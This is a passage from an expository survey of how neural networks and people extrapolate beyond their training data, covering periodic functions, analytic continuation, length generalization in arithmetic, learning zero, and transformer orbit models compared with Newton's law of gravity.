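If a network's own confidence is unreliable, one alternative is to measure how far an input is from the training data. Another is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and see whether they disagree. Rocha and colleagues tested both methods on the function sin(x² + y²). They trained on 1,200 points from a quarter of a ring, at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and tested on points at distances between 2.2 and 4.

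The function depends only on u = x² + y², the square of the distance from the origin. In training, u runs from 1 to 4.84, and in the queries it runs from 4.84 to 16. A sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so the answer for u = 8 is the same as for u = 1.72, which is inside the training range. For u = 6, subtracting 6.28 gives a negative number, which is outside that range. Subtracting a multiple of 2π brings u into the training range when u is between 7.28 and 11.12 or between 13.57 and 16, which was true of 56.3% of the queries.

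The table compares these queries with the rest. The ensemble had six networks, and "distance" is the average distance from a query to the nearest training point.

| Queries | Share | Ensemble's error | Disagreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition gives the answer | 56.3% | 4.43 | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| Repetition does not | 43.7% | 4.21 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The ensemble had large errors on both groups, and its members' predictions differed from each other by much less than those errors. Each member's curve ended in the same kind of straight piece, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. A formula for the correct rule was off by about 10⁻¹⁶ on the first group, which is only rounding error.

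Distance and disagreement both usually ranked the two groups backwards. Given one query from each group, distance rated the one that repetition could answer as more doubtful 69% of the time, and disagreement did so 67% of the time. This happened because repetition doesn't reach the band nearest to the training data, where u runs from 4.84 to 7.28.

But this ranking is backwards only for someone who knows that the function repeats. A user of the ensemble needs to know when it is wrong, and it was wrong everywhere, by slightly more on the distant group. The distance-based detector rejected all of these queries, which was the right result for that user. The user could also have noticed the problem from the outputs, because the training answers ran from −1 to 1 and errors above 4 require outputs well outside that interval.

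### Can only an exact rule show that it is right?

Rocha and colleagues conclude from this experiment that only a system committed to an exact hypothesis has a reliable internal sign that it has found the right rule. Their system searched through formulas built from a fixed list of operations and found sin(x² + y²), with a mean squared error of 8.8 × 10⁻³³ on the training data. This was roughly thirty orders of magnitude lower than the error of the best formula not equivalent to it. When they removed the sine from the list, the best remaining formula had an error of 0.022, so the training data alone showed that something was missing.

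Neural networks showed no such sign. Networks built from sine units fitted the training data 6 to 100 times more closely than ReLU networks did, but their errors on the distant queries were still between 1.10 and 1.31. Always answering 0 would have been more accurate, with an error of at most 1.

This is a real advantage for the formula search, but the sign is only as reliable as the list of operations. The training data cover 61% of one cycle, so they do not show the function repeating. A rule that follows the sine up to u = 4.84 and then continues in a straight line fits every training point just as well, but the search cannot find that rule if the list cannot express it. The knowledge that the function repeats came from including "sine" in the list. The error could be as small as 8.8 × 10⁻³³ only because the data had no noise. With noisy measurements, the winning formula could not stand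 out so sharply.

The figure of 56.3% depends on a similar choice. Sines also have the property that adding π to u changes only the sign of the answer. The training range for u is 3.84 long, which is more than π, so this property links every query to a training value. Accepting the formula means accepting this property as well as repetition, and the training data then determine every answer, including those for the remaining 43.7%.

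The rule also doesn't have to come from a search through separate formulas. Rocha and colleagues fitted the continuous family A·sin(ωu + φ) by adjusting A, ω and φ, and got an equally clear sign of success. People had again chosen the family, and had supplied u = x² + y². The experiment supports the conclusion that a system can recognize the right rule from training data if someone has already narrowed the candidates to a set that contains it and excludes close alternatives.

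Rocha and colleagues say their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One is a network whose performance outside the training range keeps improving with more data, on a rule it cannot represent exactly. A mathematical paper from the same month, September 2026, comes close to providing such a result.

### Smoothness and guaranteed error rates

The guarantee applies to *holomorphic* functions. These extend smoothly to complex numbers, and near any point they equal a power series, which is like a polynomial that may have infinitely many terms. Squares, sines and exponentials are holomorphic, but |x| is not, because it has a corner. If two holomorphic functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere on the number line where both are defined. Assuming that a rule is holomorphic therefore excludes one that follows x² up to 3 and then does something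 else.

In principle, then, exact values on an interval determine the whole curve, but small errors grow quickly in practice. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, explains that the problem has no stable solution unless the function stays below a known bound in some region of the complex plane. Even with a bound, much accuracy can be lost. When the region is a long strip, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of nearly five each time the curve is continued by another half of the strip's width. Sixteen correct digits shrink to three or four after one such step and to less than one after two.

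A polynomial that passes through every point in a large, evenly spaced set can swing wildly near the ends of the interval. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) shows that one remedy is to fit a polynomial of much lower degree by least squares. It cites an earlier finding that numerical trouble disappears when the degree is below about twice the square root of the number of points, or below 20 for 100 points.

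Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, extended this approach to functions of many variables. Each variable lies between −1 and 1 in training, and the test inputs come from a larger box. Under their assumptions, the error anywhere in that box falls at least as fast as m^(1−1/p), apart from logarithmic factors and noise, where m is the number of examples and p is between 0 and 1. A smaller p makes the error fall faster but requires a smoother function.

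Going further from the training data also requires more smoothness. Take a function of one variable that is holomorphic and bounded in an ellipse reaching from −8 to 8. With p = 1/2, the formula for the size of the box allows inputs up to 1.25, and the error shrinks like 1/m. With p = 2/3, inputs can go up to about 1.59, but the error shrinks only like 1/√m. With many variables, the limits depend on how smooth the function is in each one. If the function is increasingly smooth from one variable to the next, the box can be wider for the later variables, with no upper limit.

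Noise in the training answers limits how small the error can be. If each answer is off by at most one part in a million, the guaranteed accuracy for p = 1/2 is about one part in ten thousand, up to a constant factor.

The guarantee covers polynomials and neural networks with smooth units. Neither can represent most holomorphic functions exactly, but without noise, their errors outside the training range still go to zero as the data grow. This is strong evidence that useful extrapolation does not require copying the intended rule exactly. Rocha and colleagues could reply that some error remains for any finite amount of data, and that Adcock and colleagues designed the networks in the theorem to imitate polynomials for a box chosen in advance. The polynomial method is also generally impractical to compute. But Adcock and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on an engineering formula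 for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range fell steadily as they added examples, though more slowly than the error inside.

Assuming smoothness, like preferring short rules, needs support from knowledge of the problem. For example, solutions of many equations in physics are known to be smooth in this way.

### How people continue a curve

Psychologists have also tested how people extrapolate from examples. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, asked 108 students to learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects a person's arousal. The students saw the amount as a bar on a scale from 0 to 100, predicted the arousal by setting the length of a second bar, and then saw the right answer. The amounts in the 200 training trials were all between 30 and 70. The students then made predictions for new amounts across the whole scale, without feedback.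 Depending on the group, the rule was a straight line, an exponential curve or a quadratic curve that rose to a peak and fell again.

Inside the training range, the students were off by only 3.2 units on average, on a 250-unit response scale. Outside it, nearly all of them gave answers well beyond those they had seen, in roughly the right direction, but their predictions were consistently too low for the straight line and too high for the two curves.

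For the quadratic rule, the true answer is close to zero at both ends of the scale. The 29 students who extrapolated in both directions gave average answers of about 63 and 81 at the two ends. A ReLU network would continue the curve's slope in a straight line from the edge of the training range and reach about 77, so the students' answers were on average much closer to the network's than to the true curve. The model that best matched the students' errors worked in a similar way, recalling the closest training example and adjusting the answer using the slope between neighboring examples.

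Individual students varied widely around the averages. Some followed the quadratic curve very closely outside the training range. Five extrapolated on one side only, and two just repeated answers from training. These differences did not show up in training or on new amounts between 30 and 70. The number of different amounts in training (8, 20 or 50) had no reliable effect on the predictions.

A later experiment showed more directly which rules people favor. In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) gave people two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. All 40 training examples lay along a single line in the square of possible pairs, so countless surfaces fitted them. For rules such as the product of the inputs, their difference or the larger of the two, most people's predictions across the square were closer to the true rule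 than to any of the alternatives tested.

The researchers then rotated the surfaces by a quarter turn, so that "the larger of x and y", for example, became "the larger of x and 1 − y". The average error rose from 0.046 to 0.130 for this rule and from 0.123 to 0.247 for the difference rule. People also learned most of the rotated rules less well on the training examples, so the difficulty was not only with extrapolation. But the rotated surfaces have the same shapes as the originals, which suggests that people did well when they already had a simple description of the rule, such as "the larger of the two values".

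## Adding numbers longer than any in training, and reaching zero

Column addition is a short rule that works for numbers of any length. To add 68 and 57, start with the right column, where 8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. In the next column, 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1. No digits are left, so write down the last carry, which gives 125.

Each column takes in two digits and a carry, and produces one digit and a new carry. The two digits add up to at most 18, so if the incoming carry is 0 or 1, the total is at most 19 and the outgoing carry is also 0 or 1. The first carry is 0, so by induction no carry is ever larger than 1, however many columns there are. With ten choices for each digit and two for the carry, there are 200 possible cases. A learner that works column by column and gets all 200 right can add any two numbers.

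The set of carries {0, 1} is closed under the column step, so a sum never needs a case outside the table, however long the numbers are. This is a much stronger guarantee than knowing that two even numbers have an even sum, because the table determines every digit of the answer.

The training examples can be as short as two-digit sums, which contain all 200 cases because the tens column may or may not receive a carry. One-digit sums contain only 100, because their single column never receives one. A rule like quus can't be written as a table of this kind, because you can't tell from one column whether the full number has reached 57.

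All of this depends on the learner adding column by column. A network can get every two-digit sum right by another method.

### When the carry outgrows the table

The table of 200 cases covers only sums of two numbers. Three nines make 27, so the carry can be 2, which never happens with two numbers. The digits in a column of m numbers sum to at most 9m. If the incoming carry is at most m − 1, the total is at most 10m − 1, so the outgoing carry is also at most m − 1. Columns of nines eventually reach that limit. Three numbers need a table of 3,000 cases, and no finite table covers every m. Adding the numbers two at a time avoids the larger tables, because the carry stays at 0 or 1.

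Multiplying a long number by a single digit also uses a fixed set of carries. The largest possible total at any step is 9 × 9 + 8 = 89, so the carry never exceeds 8. But multiplying two n-digit numbers produces n rows to add up, so the carry can grow as the numbers get longer.

A different layout can stop this growth. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, puts the products of individual binary digits on a grid. At each step, the products move one cell diagonally toward the first column. Each cell in the first column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. If no cell holds more than 3, a first-column cell keeps a remainder of at most 1 and receives a carry of at most 1 and at most one new product, so it still holds no more than 3 after the step.

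Wei trained a network with 321 weights to predict single steps of this process, using numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. After each step, the program rounds the values to whole numbers, which removes small errors before they can build up. The network made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits, with 50 random pairs at each length above 16. A cell's new value depends only on the cell and its eight neighbors, and with values from 0 to 3, fewer than 10,000 neighborhoods can arise. It is therefore feasible to check the network on all of them, which would prove it correct for every length.

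Five other designs, including transformers and Mamba, also learned to predict single steps perfectly on training-sized grids. When Wei applied their steps repeatedly to larger grids, their accuracy fell to zero. According to Wei, the transformers failed because attention spreads its weights over all the cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid no longer fits a large one.

### Why ordinary transformers fail on longer sums

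Writing numbers the usual way, from left to right, makes addition harder for a language model because the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from every other column. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 = 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 = 10,000. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to work out these carries before it writes the first digit, however long the numbers are. Some researchers therefore train models to write the answer backwards, so that each digit depends only on its own column and one carry.

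Transformers can also fail because symbols appear in unfamiliar positions. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056, which include all 200 column cases. The basic model got 92% of these sums right, but only 0.08% when each number had an extra zero in front, as in 049+007=0056. It had learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the string. The extra zeros moved the plus sign from the third position to the fourth, and the longer string ended in three positions the model had never used.

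Adding the padded sums to the training set raised accuracy on them to 44%, but the model still got no genuine three-digit sums right when there was no carry into the hundreds column. In training, the hundreds digit had only been 0 or 1, because 99 + 99 = 198, and the model still treated it as a sign of a carry. Shintani then started from a similar model and added examples aimed at this fault. On three-digit sums without that carry, the new model got the thousands and hundreds digits right 69% of the time, compared with almost never before. It got the whole answer right only 3% of the time, because the lower digits were usually wrong.

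Further examples taught the model to combine the right upper digits with the right lower ones, which fixed much of this. In a slightly larger model, when the upper digits were right, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit. A final set of examples aimed at that digit raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

A model that used the same table in every column would have needed none of these repairs. The models were tiny and still got some two-digit sums wrong, so larger ones may not fail in the same order. But the experiment is good evidence that training on all 200 cases is not enough to make a transformer add column by column.

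*Position coupling* tries to supply the missing structure by giving digits with the same place value the same position label, so the ones digits of both numbers and of the answer share a label. A simplified version in Shintani's experiment raised the share of correct characters on the padded sums from 20% to 33%, but produced no fully correct answers. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) review work with full versions of position coupling, reversed numbers and other aids. They put the usual gain at two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes large gains in length as hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

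A *looped* transformer runs its data through the same layers many times, so it can take more steps for a longer sum even though its number of layers is fixed. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained such models to add binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits, then tested them on numbers with 20 to 60 digits. Ordinary transformers failed on numbers slightly longer than those in training. Some looped models kept working on much longer numbers, while others with similar accuracy in the training range soon failed.

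The results became more consistent when the number of loops varied randomly during training. A version that learned when to stop did best, averaging 39% accuracy on the longer sums. Using the known answers to choose the best number of loops for each sum would have raised this to 45%, so the models sometimes reached the right answer but didn't stop there.

### Written working and an external memory

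The largest gains came from training models on each step of the method instead of only on finished sums. In October 2025, Malach, Saremi and colleagues reported in *To Infinity and Beyond* that models trained on sums of up to five digits added 1,000-digit numbers without error. The successful models were a Mamba and an LSTM, which both keep a running memory of fixed size.

That memory on its own is too small for long sums. A model with 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰¹ states, but two 400-digit numbers have more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sums. If the model reads the problem once and then answers from memory, it can't produce all of those sums. Malach and colleagues prove that any model with a fixed memory fails on long enough problems of this kind, even if it writes out its working.

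They therefore gave the models a tool for rereading the problem. The model moves two pointers to the last digits of the two numbers. It reads one digit from each, writes the new digit and the carry, and moves both pointers one place left. When it reaches the end, it reads back the digits it wrote in reverse order to give the answer. Models trained without the tool, or without the written working, extrapolated little or not at all. Transformers trained on the same worked examples with the same tool also failed on longer sums.

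Malach and colleagues also explain why a method of this kind can extend to any length. They consider a learner with a table that gives the next step for each pairing of the calculation's current state with the symbol just read. If the training examples contain every pair that matters, the learner can handle problems of any length. This generalizes the argument from 200 column cases. The learner in the proof also stops if it meets a pair that is not in its table, which reliably indicates that the pair was not in its training examples.

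The proof applies to that simple learner and does not cover a Mamba network trained in the usual way. The evidence for the network is its perfect score in tests of up to 1,000 digits. The researchers trained the models on worked examples from a program that carries out long addition, so the models learned to follow a given procedure accurately, which is easier than discovering it from finished sums.

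The same approach worked for multiplying a long number by a number of one or two digits. After training on 10-digit numbers, Mamba multiplied 1,000-digit ones without error. Keeping the second number short also limits the size of the carries.

Papazov and colleagues got a similar result with even fewer examples. They trained a small network on 225 worked sums of numbers with up to three digits, and found no errors up to 2,450 digits, where their computer ran out of memory. The network reads and writes one cell of a grid at a time. Its training examples show what the teaching program writes and where it moves, but not the program's internal state, so the network has to learn what to remember.

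The 225 sums can't have included all 200 column cases. They were the 100 one-digit sums, 100 sums of three-digit numbers with a repeated digit (such as 777 + 444), and 25 random ones. The one-digit sums have no incoming carries. The repeated-digit sums cover an incoming carry for only the 45 digit pairs that add up to 10 or more, which leaves 55 pairs. The 25 random sums have at most 50 columns with an incoming carry, so at least five cases were missing. But a system that reads one digit at a time may not need them all, because a carry of 1 followed by a 4 gives the same running total as a 5 with no carry, and what comes next is the same.

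Random tests can miss important failures. A carry passes through a column unchanged only when the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits, so the chance of a carry passing through 20 given columns in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, added random binary numbers with 2,000 digits correctly but failed on some very regular sums with only a few digits. Papazov and colleagues therefore also tested all 100 pairs of long numbers made of one repeated digit. These pairs still leave out 999…9 + 1, in which a single carry travels the whole length of the number.

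The researchers relied on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. That doesn't rule out a proof for one particular program. People can prove that column addition works, and a proof about this network might be possible too.

### How long the training examples need to be

Two-digit examples are enough for a learner that is known to work column by column. For transformers in general, it is much harder to determine how long the training examples must be. Earlier work had proved that a sufficient length exists for some tasks, but not what it is. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds on that length, for idealized transformers with one or two layers.

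The proof shows how to build, for each long input, a short input on which the trained model and the intended rule each behave almost as they do on the long one. If the model and the rule agree on all short inputs, they must then nearly agree on the long one. The length required of the short inputs increases with the number of different symbols, the size of the model's weights and the accuracy wanted.

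*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) covers transformers with any number of layers, but assumes that they store numbers with a fixed precision and have no position labels. The paper shows that such a transformer is equivalent to a machine that never returns to a state it has left, and so can change state only a limited number of times. If two of these transformers agree on every input up to the length that allows the longest possible chain of state changes, they agree on all inputs.

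This guarantee does not extend to column addition. The carry can switch between 0 and 1 any number of times, and a machine that never returns to an earlier state can't track it. So a transformer of this type that reads the columns in order without writing down the carries must get some long sums wrong. For transformers with higher precision, Henry and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length in every case.

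According to their theory, when training examples are too short to show all the relevant behavior, making them longer can help far more than adding more of them. In their experiments, models often learned more from a few long strings than from many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

### Testing whether A + B equals B + A

A different approach is to check whether a model's answers obey the laws of arithmetic. Addition is *commutative*, meaning that the order of the two numbers does not matter. If a model gives different answers for A + B and B + A, at least one is wrong, and someone can detect the error without knowing the correct sum.

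Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested this law on 50,000 pairs of numbers, some with up to 20 digits. They counted a violation when a model added a pair correctly in one order but not in the other. The smallest Llama 3.1 model had the most violations, with 13,324 pairs, or about 27%. But the same model had only 6 when it chose its words with some randomness and the researchers required consistent results over ten attempts.

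A high count can also come from low accuracy rather than from the order of the numbers. This model got only about 43% of the sums right. If its errors in the two orders were unrelated, it would get the first order right and the second wrong for about 25% of the pairs (0.43 × 0.57), which is close to the highest count. The violations therefore mostly reflect the model's low accuracy on long addition.

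The researchers counted violations only for Llama 3 to 3.3 and Qwen2.5 models, all from 2024. Language models have improved so much since then that the counts can't be used to judge current models.

Another of their tests gives stronger evidence that models relied on familiar digits. They replaced the ten digits with other symbols, such as Y for 7, which changes the names in the column table but not the method. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, fell from 99.8% to 7.5%, though part of the drop may come from having to translate the symbols. Training on long written reasoning seemed to help. With the new symbols, a small Llama model's accuracy at adding the digits in each column fell from 20% to 0.1%, but the accuracy of a version trained on another model's reasoning fell only from 46% to 40%.

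A model could always obey the commutative law and still get every sum wrong, for example by adding the numbers and then adding 1. Multiplication and quus are also commutative. A stronger pair of laws determines every sum of positive whole numbers. Adding 1 to a number gives the next number, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 for all positive whole numbers x and y. For example, 5 + 2 = (5 + 1) + 1 = 7. But no finite number of tests can confirm that the second law holds for every x and y. A proof has to use what is known about how the system computes its answers, as the carry argument does.

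### Models trained without zero

Longer sums still use familiar digits. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether transformers could extend arithmetic to 0, a number that had never appeared in training as an operand or a result. They trained the models on 10,000 problems with two to four single digits, such as 4+9-8+8=13. Every test problem had 0 as an operand or a result, as in 3-3=0 and 2+6+0=8.

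The training data included the symbol 0, but only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. The possible training answers ran from −26 to 36, excluding 0. Zero was therefore well inside the range of training answers, but it was still out-of-distribution because the process that generated the examples could never produce it as an answer.

Training included calculations that pass through zero. For example, 3-3+5=5 fits the rule for training examples, although its running total is 0 after the first two numbers. A model that worked from left to right would therefore already have needed some way to represent zero, but no training example had zero as its answer or as one of the numbers to add.

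The researchers compared a small transformer with larger ones the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Some of the larger models had first trained on ordinary English text, because some psychologists think language helps children form new number concepts. One version of this text kept number words but contained no mathematical symbols, and no digits except in dates and times. All the models learned the arithmetic without zero, but none learned to solve problems with zero, and their accuracy on these did not improve even after 50,000 training steps. Two open models with about a billion weights failed in the same way.

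Zeng and colleagues mixed between 1 and 1,024 problems involving zero into the training set. With 64 of them, or 0.64% of the training data, the model already trained on the filtered English text got more than 60% of new zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90% right. A model of the same size without the language training needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. The language training therefore reduced the number of examples needed but did not remove the need for them.

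The researchers repeated the experiment with each of the other digits left out in turn, to find out whether zero was unusually hard. The digits 4, 5 and 6 were the easiest to handle without training examples, and 0, 1 and 9 were the hardest. In base 8, which uses the digits 0 to 7, the hardest were 0, 1 and 7. These results suggest that much of zero's difficulty comes from its position at the end of the range of digits, although the introduction to *Nothing from Something* calls zero a special case.

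The errors fit this explanation. For four of the missing digits, the last column of the table shows the digit that the model most often seemed to use instead when the missing digit appeared in a problem. Each result comes from one training run.

| Missing digit | Most common wrong answer when the digit was the answer | Most common stand-in when the digit was in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (59% of errors) | 4 (41% of errors) |
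| 1 | 0 (35%) | 3 (59%) |
| 5 | 6 (52%) | 6 (80%) |
| 9 | 8 (66%) | 6 (53%) |

When the answer should have been 0, the model most often gave −1. When 0 was one of the numbers to add, the model most often treated it as 4 or 5. For every missing digit except 5, the most common substitute was closer to 5. The models thus seem to have placed an unfamiliar digit near the middle of the familiar ones, which works better for a 4 than for a 0. This resembles the drift toward an average answer that Kang and colleagues found in image and text networks, although the cause may be different.

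These results are good evidence that small transformers do not work out the meaning of zero from arithmetic examples that don't include it, but they don't show whether larger models can. Zeng and colleagues did not test models that reason in writing before answering, but they mention doing so as a next step.

People were also slow to treat zero as a number. Babylonian scribes, who wrote numbers in base 60, used a placeholder to distinguish 3,601 (one 3,600, no sixties and one unit) from 61 (one sixty and one unit), but they did not treat the placeholder as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta formally defined zero as a number in 628. Like the Babylonians, the models had used 0 inside longer numbers but never on its own.

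### Enlarging a number system

Zero is needed for subtraction. The positive whole numbers are not closed under subtraction, because 3 − 3 and 3 − 5 have no answer among them. Mathematicians therefore extend the system to the *integers*, which also include zero and the negative whole numbers. Subtracting one integer from another always gives an integer.

One could restore closure by defining a − b as 1 whenever b is at least as large as a. Every subtraction would then have a positive answer, but 3 − 5 would be 1, and adding 5 back would give 6 instead of 3. Mathematicians therefore also require that the new numbers obey the usual laws of addition and that subtraction undo addition. These requirements leave essentially one choice, because any larger system that meets them contains a copy of the integers.

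We can build the integers from positive whole numbers alone. The pair (a, b) stands for a − b, and (a, b) and (c, d) represent the same integer if a + d = b + c, a condition that involves only addition. For example, (3, 3) and (7, 7) represent the same integer because 3 + 7 = 3 + 7. The sum of two pairs is found by adding their first numbers and adding their second numbers, so (3, 3) + (5, 1) = (8, 4). This represents the same integer as (5, 1), because 8 + 1 = 4 + 5. Adding (3, 3) left the integer unchanged, as adding zero should.

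This construction bears on an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which Zeng and colleagues discuss. Fodor held that nobody can learn a more powerful set of concepts from a weaker one, because the weaker set cannot express the new hypothesis. In this case, someone who knows only positive numbers, but can form pairs and treat different pairs as equal, has everything needed to define zero. The hard part is thinking of the definition and seeing a reason to adopt it. The training in Zeng and colleagues' main experiment gave the models no such reason, because it never penalized them for the gap at zero.

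Some gaps can't be filled without giving up a law of arithmetic. Fractions make it possible to divide by any number except zero. If 1 ÷ 0 were some number x, then 0 × x would equal 1. But those laws give 0 × x = (0 + 0) × x = 0 × x + 0 × x, and subtracting 0 × x from both sides leaves 0 × x = 0. Ordinary arithmetic therefore leaves division by zero undefined.

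## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planets' positions very well, but they only described orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of force under which the sun pulls on a planet with a strength proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling objects.

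In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and one star of 0.5 to 5 times the mass of our sun. The simulation included the star's pull on each planet but left out the much weaker pull between planets. Each training sequence listed the positions of the star and planets either every week or every six months.

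The transformer had 109 million weights and learned to predict a planet's next position from the earlier ones. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens. The predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside the training set. The squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is, and it was still about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

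The new solar systems came from the same simulation, so these predictions were interpolation. The researchers wanted to know whether the network could also answer a new kind of question about familiar orbits, such as how strongly the star pulls on the planet.

### The inductive bias probe

A network that has learned a theory of its data should use that theory when it generalizes from a few examples of a new task. The *inductive bias probe* tests this by fine-tuning copies of a network on many small artificial tasks and checking for a pattern in how they generalize.

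Vafa and colleagues also used the probe on a simpler problem, in which a piece starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left or right. They gave each square a random value of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 move sequences labeled with the value of their final square, and had it label other sequences. They did this 100 times with new random values. A network that tracks the piece's position should give the same label to sequences that end on the same square, such as "one step right" and "two steps right, one step left." Over many repetitions, it should often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, even though the moves it predicted were always legal.

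Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks trained on records of games nearly always predict legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned such a network to output the board position, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect position frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one. A network needs only the features of the board that determine legal moves to predict them.

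In Newton's theory, the state of an orbit consists of the masses and the relative position and velocity. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on simple formulas computed from the state and compared its answers with those of an oracle model, which received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

No network could have passed this test perfectly, because a planet's mass has no effect on its orbit when the star is far heavier. The force on the planet is GmM/r², where m is its mass, M is the star's mass, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Acceleration is force divided by m, so m cancels and leaves GM/r². Two planets with different masses can therefore follow the same orbit, so their positions do not show which is heavier. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs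 of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion reveals both masses. The probe results were still poor, which is stronger evidence that the network had not learned Newton's theory.

### Five formulas for one force

The researchers next fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the force vector on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct vector at 1% of the positions. They scaled the vectors so that the longest in each orbit had length 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The correct vector always points to the sun, and after scaling, its length depends only on the distance. The model predicted the vectors poorly, but a simple method that used the two labeled examples with the most similar states did well.

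*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same weakness in a similar transformer trained on far fewer orbits. After fine-tuning on 25 labeled forces per orbit, the force directions it predicted had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true directions, or an angle of about 70 degrees. The best of nine versions reached 0.54, or about 57 degrees.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned their model to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula, to describe its predictions. Here is Newton's law, followed by one of the formulas they recovered:

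F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

The second formula does not contain the distance, so doubling the planet's distance doesn't change the force, whereas in Newton's law it cuts the force to a quarter. The mass has little effect on the force. The outer cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so even a mass ten times larger can't double the force.

The researchers repeated the search on five random samples of the test data, which they call galaxies. They got five different formulas, three of which leave out the distance. When they applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, they found Newton's law all five times, so the search method did not cause the inconsistent formulas.

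Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the same fine-tuned network was used each time, and it computes a single function. A more likely explanation is that no short formula described its predictions well, so the search found a different poor approximation in each sample. In either case, the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

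The researchers also tried three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model the positions in five orbits and a few force values, without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but much stronger models have appeared since.

### Why accurate orbits need no force

Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict an orbit. With the star at the origin, every point (x, y) on the ellipse satisfies

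r + ax + by = c

where r is the distance to the star and a, b and c are constants for that orbit. Three positions give three equations, which determine the constants. Kepler also found that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which tells us how far along the ellipse the planet will be at the next step. This calculation uses neither a force nor a mass, and a network that sees hundreds of past positions has more than enough information for it.

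A circular orbit contains no information about how the force changes with distance. The distance is always the same, so an inverse-square force, an inverse-cube force and a constant force all fit if their strength is chosen to match. Elongated orbits narrow the range of possible force laws, as do several planets around the same star. But a network that fits a separate ellipse to each planet can predict all the orbits without comparing the planets.

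Accurate orbit predictions are weak evidence that a network has learned the law of gravity, because Kepler's and Newton's rules give the same predictions for a single planet around a single star, the only kind of motion in the training data. Their predictions differ if a spacecraft fires its engine or a second star comes close. The path is then no longer a single ellipse, but Newton's law of gravity still applies.

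### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the transformer's failure to design choices, beginning with the 7,000 bins. Each bin is a separate token that starts with its own random list of numbers, so before training, neighboring bins are no more alike than distant ones. In the trained model that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists explained only about 86% of the variation. Earth's orbit spans just 140 bins, so imprecise coordinates distort it badly. A network without accurate distances will struggle to compute a force that depends on them, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store positions in a less direct form.

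The researchers trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew away, but adding random noise to the past positions during training largely solved this. The researchers then tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from the networks' internal signals. When the networks received the last 100 positions, the formula explained about 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's measurements, but only about 90% of the variation in the force. When they received only the last two positions, it explained about 99.9% for the force and 90% for the ellipse.

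The arithmetic of a single step explains why a network with two positions represents the force. If the time between positions is Δt, then approximately

next position = 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × GM × current/r³

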